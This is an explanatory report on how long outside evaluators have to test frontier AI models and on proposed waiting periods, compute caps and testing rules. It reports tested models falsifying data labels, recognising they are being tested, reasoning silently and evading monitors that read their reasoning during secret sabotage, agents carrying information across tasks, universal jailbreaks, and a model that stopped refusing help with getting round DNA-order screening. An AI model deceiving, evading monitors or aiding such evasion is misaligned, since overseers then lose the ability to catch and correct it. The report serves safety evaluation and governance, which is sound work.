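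Some testing windows also end too late to inform internal deployment. According to the survey, outside testing of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company, whereas xAI reported that outside tests of Grok 4 finished before its staff used the model widely.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while people testing o3 had days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. One of them called this reckless and argued that more capable models needed more caution. The Financial Times also reported that GPT-4's testers did not find some dangerous capabilities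 until two months into their work.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had criticised testing checkpoints instead of the released model, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

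The published windows partly support the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but METR had only six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. METR's 15 days or three weeks with o3 were longer than the reported "days", though other testers of o3 may have had less time. The windows have not kept shrinking since then. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 later in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 Apollo had three days with one OpenAI model and SecureBio had 18 days with the next.

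The discovery after two months is the strongest point against short windows, but its strength depends on why the discovery took so long. GPT-4's testers had few of today's benchmarks. If they hadn't yet tested a subject, testers could now find the same ability in minutes with a prepared set of questions. But if they first had to learn how the model reacted and then build on what they learned, a one-week test could miss a similar ability today, even with many more testers.

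Automation is a good answer for benchmarks and for much of the search for misbehaviour, but a weaker answer to another criticism in the same report, about fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning test, the developer trains a copy of the model further on specialist material to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it. This requires custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Even so, running other tests faster doesn't replace the result a developer misses by skipping this one.

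### The shortest windows so far

The cards and reports show how quickly evaluators have finished each kind of test:

| Type of test | Shortest time reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 6 days (METR, o1-preview) | METR had already worked with the related o1-mini for six days |
| Biology tests, first findings | 4 days (SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra) | Whether a repair would work |
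| Biology tests, whole assessment | 8 days (SecureBio, GPT-5.5) | Effects on people working in a laboratory |
| Biological red teaming | 2 to 3 days or more, within one week (CAISI, Claude Opus 4.5) | What a longer search would find |
| Sabotage of safety research | 3 working days (AISI, Claude Opus 4.6) | Other risks from misalignment |
| Deception and sabotage | 3 days (Apollo, GPT-6 Astra) | Whether the good results meant anything |
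| Finding a universal jailbreak | 6 hours of expert work (AISI, GPT-5.5) | Whether the final safeguards worked |
| Autonomous attack on a web browser | 41 hours of running time (OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra) | How often the model would succeed |

These windows show what evaluators managed to do, but not whether they had enough time, because evaluators choose tests that fit the time available. If AISI had received three weeks with Opus 4.6 instead of three days, it might have tested for more kinds of sabotage and found one. A fair check would be to let the same evaluators work on the same model for another month and see what they had missed. Repeating this over several models would show which tests are complete after a week.

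The browser attack is the only entry whose testing window was set mainly by the length of a run. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The second stage depended on the first, so the two could not run at the same time, and Astra could already use up to 64 helper agents at once. A test that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure. In a separate run, the model took over an operating system within 12 hours, so even attacks by the same model need very different time limits.

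Apollo completed tens of thousands of runs in its three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this setting is below 0.015% by the 3/n rule. If Apollo completed all 30,000 runs during its two days of high-volume access, it averaged more than ten a minute.

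Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the testing window was limited and references to a test often appeared in the model's reasoning. At the second-highest reasoning setting, these references appeared in 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, they appeared in 51% of Astra's samples. More runs alone could not have removed the doubt they raised. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to assess at all.

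AISI's work on the same model was also incomplete. It was testing whether people or software could still catch Astra misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Four tests without agents gave worrying results. For instance, when Astra had to answer competition maths problems without writing anything down first, it had a time horizon of 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do so much without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. But AISI could not complete its tests with agents, so it did not learn whether Astra would get past monitors in practice. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

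OpenAI's own tests fill some of this gap. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, the model sometimes avoided setting off the alarm that calls in the security team, but a stricter monitor that checked its actions as well as its reasoning detected nearly every attempt. AISI therefore couldn't finish testing for a danger that OpenAI had already found reason to take seriously, and readers have only OpenAI's results for it.

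Sometimes a missing result had little to do with the number of testing days. For example, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that this left the public with no idea whether those safeguards were good enough. That is a slight overstatement, since other red teams had tested the final version against known attacks. With another week, though, OpenAI could have sent AISI a working version.

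Every testing window in the table was too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks after months of preparation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on earlier laboratory studies, written tests and red teaming. Like Anthropic with its most capable models, OpenAI assumed that the model could give people without expert training meaningful help with known biological threats, and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Assuming that a model has a dangerous capability is a much better substitute for a missing test than assuming that the model is safe.

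### Time to consider the results

STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a question about how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues point out that many teams conduct and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgments more likely. A developer can release a model the day after a benchmark finishes, but that leaves little time for someone to notice that a score looks odd, find out why, and persuade the people in charge that it matters.

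STREAM covers the quality of reports, not the quality of the tests. Its checklist requires only that the developer state the time allowed for testing, so a developer that allowed a single afternoon could apparently satisfy the item by saying so. Publishing the figure would still be useful, because outsiders could then object that an afternoon was too short.

OpenAI does not give this figure for GPT-6 Astra. It says that an internal report on the evidence for safeguards informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and its leadership's decision, but it does not say how many days the group had to consider that evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study that compares recent model reports with STREAM, notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with government institutes, so some of these institutes may know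 more than the public does.

For a few models, the published dates set an upper limit on how long the developer could consider an outside evaluator's last results:

| Model | Last dated step by the evaluator | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR finished testing on 9 September 2024 | 12 September | 3 |
| GPT-5 | METR had preliminary results on 1 August 2025 | 7 August | 6 |
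| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI finished on 20 or 21 November 2025 | 24 November | 3 or 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November 2026 | 17 November | 4 |

The last gap ran from a Friday to a Tuesday, with only one full working day in between, but OpenAI had already known SecureBio's most important finding for more than two weeks.

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent can get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. When SecureBio switched off the separate software that blocks biological requests, earlier OpenAI models still refused every request in this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but a user could have applied much of that help to the dangerous sequence.

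SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after it got access. On 6 November, it received updated versions, including one that refused every request even without the blocking software, and it delivered its final report a week later. Versions with all the released product's safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if someone got past the blocking software or had permission to use the model without it.

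With a one-week window, SecureBio would still have found this flaw but could not have tested the repair. The 18 days gave it time for one round of finding, fixing and retesting, and the benchmark was ready before the model arrived. If the retest had found another flaw, a second round at the same pace would have taken another two weeks, but the release was four days away.

The case also suggests that a list of dates would be a better disclosure than a single number of days. Developers begin to interpret results while other tests are still running, so "time for interpretation" has no clear starting point. From SecureBio's four dates, readers can work out when each finding reached OpenAI and what OpenAI could do about it. If the developer added the date it decided to release the model, readers could also see how long it had considered each result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated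 17 November, the day of the release, and SecureBio published its report on 2 December.

Some mistakes are found only after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section of Astra's system card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had configured wrongly. Neither change altered the decision to release the model. But a similar configuration error in a test of dangerous abilities could matter a great deal, and a few more days of checking before release might catch it.

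### When the next version arrives within weeks

A testing window for each release makes most sense when releases are far apart, but OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 were close together. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and an agent product called dots, which runs on Astra, on 29 September. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to those two models, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November.

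Suppose OpenAI had given the same evaluators four weeks before each of these five launches, close to the 20 business days that some standards recommend. From 9 to 22 September, the evaluators would have had three products to test at once. OpenAI would also have had to finish the October update of GPT-6 Sol by 9 September, almost two weeks before it released the original. More evaluators could have divided the work, but OpenAI would still have had to slow its releases or prepare several versions well in advance.

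Closely spaced releases make some tests easier. An evaluator that tested the previous version has its software ready, knows the developer's staff, and can compare the new results with recent ones, as AISI did with Claude Opus 4.6. An organisation that tests every version may spend more time with a family of models over a year than any single testing window suggests.

A developer can also skip tests for dangerous abilities that a weaker model is very unlikely to have. OpenAI did not run its tests for the higher of its two biological danger levels on GPT-6 Luna, because the model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower level. Skipping them is reasonable if the lower-level tests measure the abilities that the higher-level tests require.

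A small change in version number, as from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, is not a good reason to shorten tests, though. SecureBio found no clear jump in GPT-6.2's biological abilities, with some scores slightly up and others down, but the early version had lost nearly all the refusals that SecureBio had seen in earlier models on the DNA test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further changes that OpenAI reported. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released to reach the "High" level of its scale for AI that can improve AI. It showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

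The quick tests are therefore worth repeating for every version, however small the change. SecureBio's benchmark detected the lost refusals within four days. Changes that quick tests don't measure would still need slower tests at regular intervals, like the twice-yearly trials that METR proposes.

A new product can need testing even when the model inside it has already been released. Dots keep working on a user's behalf for long periods, so one of OpenAI's tests for them measured whether an agent still respected each task's limits after completing other tasks in between. OpenAI found moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. It found no severe breaches. A testing window tied only to the launch of Astra, the underlying model, would have ended before anyone tested Dots.

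Frequent releases also leave outside readers less time to check what developers publish. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's system card from June 2026, notes that the card was 319 pages long and followed similar ones for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The reviewer skipped much of what had not changed. The later *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which covers another card of more than 200 pages, states a policy of concentrating on the changes. This is practical, but a weakness that persists from version to version will get less attention each time.

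Short gaps between releases affect slow tests most. A four-week study of people using GPT-6 Sol that began on the day of its release would have ended on 20 October, almost two weeks after OpenAI published the card for the model's update.

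## Fixed waiting periods in rules and proposals

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks has little time for slow tests unless something makes it wait. The EU has published a minimum time for evaluating models, and the United States has set up a voluntary review. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several researchers proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Proposed waits range from 10 days to nine months, and their effect depends on which event starts the wait and what the developer may do during it.

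### Twenty business days in Europe

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The code, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most of the major risks and most ways of testing for them. Evaluators need the model to do this work, so the period in effect starts when they get access. Developers that sign the code agree to assess these risks before they put a model on the European market, so the release has to wait.

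Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, and others have to show this some other way. Even a signatory could argue that a particular test needs less time, since the code says only "most".

The code also lets a developer skip external evaluators if it can show that a new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. This makes sense for a weaker model but is riskier for an update to a leading one. A developer that compared only ability scores could have claimed the exemption for GPT-6.2 Astra and missed what SecureBio found, which was that an early version had stopped refusing some requests.

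AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete all the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new. The standard is voluntary and doesn't block a release by itself, but an evaluator can cite it when asking a developer for more time.

Evaluators' experience supports a period of about 20 business days. METR planned about a month for its own procedure, and Charnock and colleagues found three weeks too short for developing new methods. Most testing windows reported in system cards are shorter than 20 business days. But this period suits tests by software and experts much better than trials with human participants, since the laboratory work in Active Site's trial took twice as long.

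One objection to a 20-day minimum is that the model may change before the time is up. SecureBio received a repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after the first, so an evaluator who spent four weeks on the first would have described a model that OpenAI no longer planned to release. The developer could keep the model unchanged for four weeks, but it couldn't then make the repairs testers ask for. It would be better to run the slow tests on an early version, as Anthropic did with its uplift trials, and repeat the fast ones on every later version.

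### The American review and the order of testing

In June 2026, the US government issued Executive Order 14409, which press reports described as creating a voluntary 30-day review of new models. If the reports meant calendar days, the period is two days longer than Europe's. A developer can decline a voluntary review, so the order doesn't block a release. The government finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders could not compare the 30 days with the work agencies planned to do in them.

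In September, US officials asked that American agencies test new models before the UK's AISI. Neither government's evaluators need the other's results, so they can work in parallel. For Claude Opus 4.5, AISI had eight days and the US's CAISI had a week. Testing for those periods takes eight days in total if both start on the same day, but 15 if AISI has to wait for CAISI to finish.

Longer tests make the delay longer. If American agencies used a full 30 days and AISI then took 20 business days, the two reviews would take 58 calendar days instead of 30. The developer would have to postpone the release or give AISI less time, and a company with a launch date would probably give AISI less time.

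Repairs would also start later. If AISI had begun its work on GPT-5.6 a week later, OpenAI's engineers would have heard about the first universal jailbreak a week later.

One advantage of testing in sequence is that AISI could check repairs that the American tests had prompted. But AISI could also start testing at the same time as the Americans and check the repairs in a second round. A short head start for the American agencies would add little delay, at most two days if they wanted only two days alone with the model.

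### Waiting before a model helps build its successors

Delaying a model's public release doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the developer also holds back development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Anthropic, which at the time had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law on frontier AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model internally to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

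The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help improve the next generation of models. Amodei regards much of this as ordinary. For example, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. He considers it dangerous for a model to build its successor by itself, and for that successor to do the same, without people intervening or understanding the process. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this.

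The wait would not delay a release. Under this rule alone, a company could sell a model to customers on the day training finished, but would have to keep it out of its own research for two or three months. Separate parts of Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have government agencies or licensed organisations test the models too.

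Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment, though no law requires it. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the period, and that he thinks even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

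That is a reason for some wait, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticises Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

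Fourteen days is enough time for METR's usual agent tests and far longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But the new promise restricts only one kind of use, so employees could still use the model for other work during that time, including on the company's own systems, unless Anthropic's other reviews prevented it.

### What starts the clock

"After training" is a vague starting point for a waiting period, because developers often continue to train a model while they test it. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting the period when the developer files a hash of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. Until the period ended, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The law would initially require 10 days and might later raise this to 90.

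Wang's main reason for a longer wait is that more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory. The Hugging Face attack involved at least two of these.

The developer could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. Wang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. They could also collect improvements in method during the pause and apply them all at once when training resumed.

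Under this rule, a company always works with a slightly old model. If it files a new checkpoint every week and the wait is 10 days, the newest checkpoint its staff may use will be between 10 and 17 days old. With a 90-day wait, it will be between 90 and 97 days old.

The hash also identifies which version the evaluators tested, but it delays repairs because retrained weights have a new hash and the wait starts again. If testers find a flaw on day four and engineers finish retraining the model on day eight, staff can use the repaired weights on day 18 with a 10-day wait, or on day 98 with a 90-day wait. An engineer in a hurry might instead leave the weights alone and add software that blocks the bad outputs. Wang allows an auditor to release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model is already causing damage and a patched one could counter it.

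Amodei's rule would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company might try to avoid it by improving its model in small steps. Suppose an improvement of 30% counts as significant and each version is 10% better than the last. If the company compares each version only with the one before, none has to wait. Wang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The third version, which is 33% better than that model, would trigger the rule. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

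Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has used it for at least 90 days. The 90 days would start at public release, and developers could still take time before then to build safeguards. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

Patel mainly worries that leading companies will stop releasing their best models and use them only to build better ones. He argues that a model some people consider too dangerous to release is even more dangerous when it is building its successor, since safeguards too weak to stop a user from making a weapon can't be trusted to catch agents that sabotage the next model's training.

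Ninety days of public use would have the same benefits and risks as a staged release, on a larger scale. But a model could pose one of the two dangers that Patel compares without the other. If it is well behaved but easy to misuse, keeping it inside the company may be safer than Patel suggests.

| Proposal | Wait | Clock starts | What the developer can't do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | End of training | Use the model to make future models more capable |
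| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
| Wang's proposed law | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | Public release | Use the model to build its successor |
| An idea from the AI Futures Project, quoted by Wang | 9 months | Training of the model | Use the model in AI research |

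Only Anthropic's wait is in effect, and it is voluntary.

### How much the wait would slow AI research

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much a fixed wait for each new generation of models would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, rather than by 60 days for every generation, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

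The main assumption is that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let w be the wait in days, and let s₁ and s₂ be the speed of research with the old and the new model. The time lost in one generation is

delay = w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

A waiting period delays research most when the new model is a large step forward. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 60-day wait sets the company back 20 days, because with the new model it could have done the same work in 40. Over six such generations it would lose 120 days. If the new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, each wait sets the company back about five and a half days.

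Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the 14-day wait. With six generations, his total is 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. He calls his assumptions optimistic and still considers 84 days far too short.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delay to two earlier milestones. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland also uses the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

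Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not gain that much time. In their results, lengthening the waiting period from 14 days to 60 added 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, so the real figure could be quite different.

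A 60-day wait can do little to slow AI research and still be long enough for useful tests of a single model. It would cover eight weeks of laboratory work if the team had recruited participants beforehand, but not the months of analysis that followed Active Site's trial.

### Capping research computing

Some researchers would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work. A company would log every job on its processors, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that couldn't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

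In an example of such a disclosure, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put stronger policies in place.

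A year is nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates use different endpoints. The cap slows research all the time, whichever model researchers use, whereas during a waiting period they can still run as many experiments as they like with the older model.

The cap would help testers indirectly. If new models arrived less often, a slow trial would be more likely to finish while its results still mattered, and a company could use some of the freed processors for tests. But a cap wouldn't guarantee testers any time with a particular model, because a company could obey it and still release a model the day after training.

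Sorting the work is also difficult because, as Dean and Larsen admit, capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. For example, a company can use software that runs thousands of agent tasks to test a model for safety or to train it to do better. Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as rules that delay internal use, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the delay would bring longer-term benefits. They consider the two options close enough that they would support either one if it were much easier to adopt.

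### Fixed days or completed tests

A rule could require developers to complete a list of tests instead of waiting a set number of days. A developer could then release a model, or start using it in research, as soon as the last test was done.

The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that it is easy to check and hard to dispute. An outsider needs only the dates when evaluators and customers got access. Nobody has to agree on how many hours of red teaming are enough, or whether a model's score is reassuring. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements about when to block a model, given the current state of risk assessment.

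A wait before internal use is harder to check. A filed hash shows when a checkpoint existed, but not whether somebody secretly used it the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that inspectors would need audited records of a company's computing for this too, because the company could do forbidden work on unmonitored processors. These records would resemble those needed for a computing cap, so a waiting period loses much of its apparent simplicity. Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could also help by questioning staff and inspecting logs.

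A fixed waiting period also removes a reason to hurry. If a developer must wait 28 days anyway, it can't launch sooner by finishing its tests in five days instead of ten, and testers can follow up a strange result without delaying the launch. They may also find a problem that no list of required tests would have covered. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, few lists would have included a test of whether agents working on separate tasks would set up a message board.

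But a fixed waiting period would count days when little testing happens, such as those when METR was waiting to learn which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. A better rule would start counting days only when evaluators had a working version of the right model and answers to their essential questions, and would stop counting if access failed. This would be fairer to testers but would give people more to argue about.

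A fixed waiting period also applies equally to models and tests that need different amounts of time. Twenty business days is far longer than a set of multiple-choice questions takes, but too short for a study of a month's use. A developer that had prepared well and bought more computers would wait as long as one that had done neither. The minimum could become the normal wait, even for a model that needed twice as long.

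A list of required tests fits the time that testing takes much better than a fixed waiting period does. If the list includes a trial in which people grow cells for eight weeks, everyone can see why the wait is eight weeks. Developers also have good reason to prepare early and run independent tests in parallel, because they can then release the model sooner.

Developers have the same reason to cut back the tests themselves. If the list requires "red teaming by outside experts", a developer could hire two people for an afternoon and mark the item as done. To prevent this, regulators would have to specify the number of hours, the level of access and the experience required of the experts, and update these requirements as models changed.

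Requiring a good result instead of a completed test would prevent some of this, but the developer might never get one. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule against universal jailbreaks could have blocked all of them. Some people would welcome that. A regulator that wanted to allow releases would have to decide how difficult a jailbreak must be, which is the kind of judgement a fixed waiting period avoids.

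A rule can also combine the two by requiring the developer to wait until the tests are complete, but never less than a fixed number of days. With a minimum of 28 days, a developer whose tests took ten days would wait 28 days, and one that ran an eight-week trial would wait 56 days. Developers would gain nothing by rushing short tests, though they would still want to shorten any that took more than 28 days.

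Anthropic's delay to its next model has this form. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is not good enough. Lifland's modelling suggests this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

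Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether that progress is enough. The law Amodei proposes would let the government block the training of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
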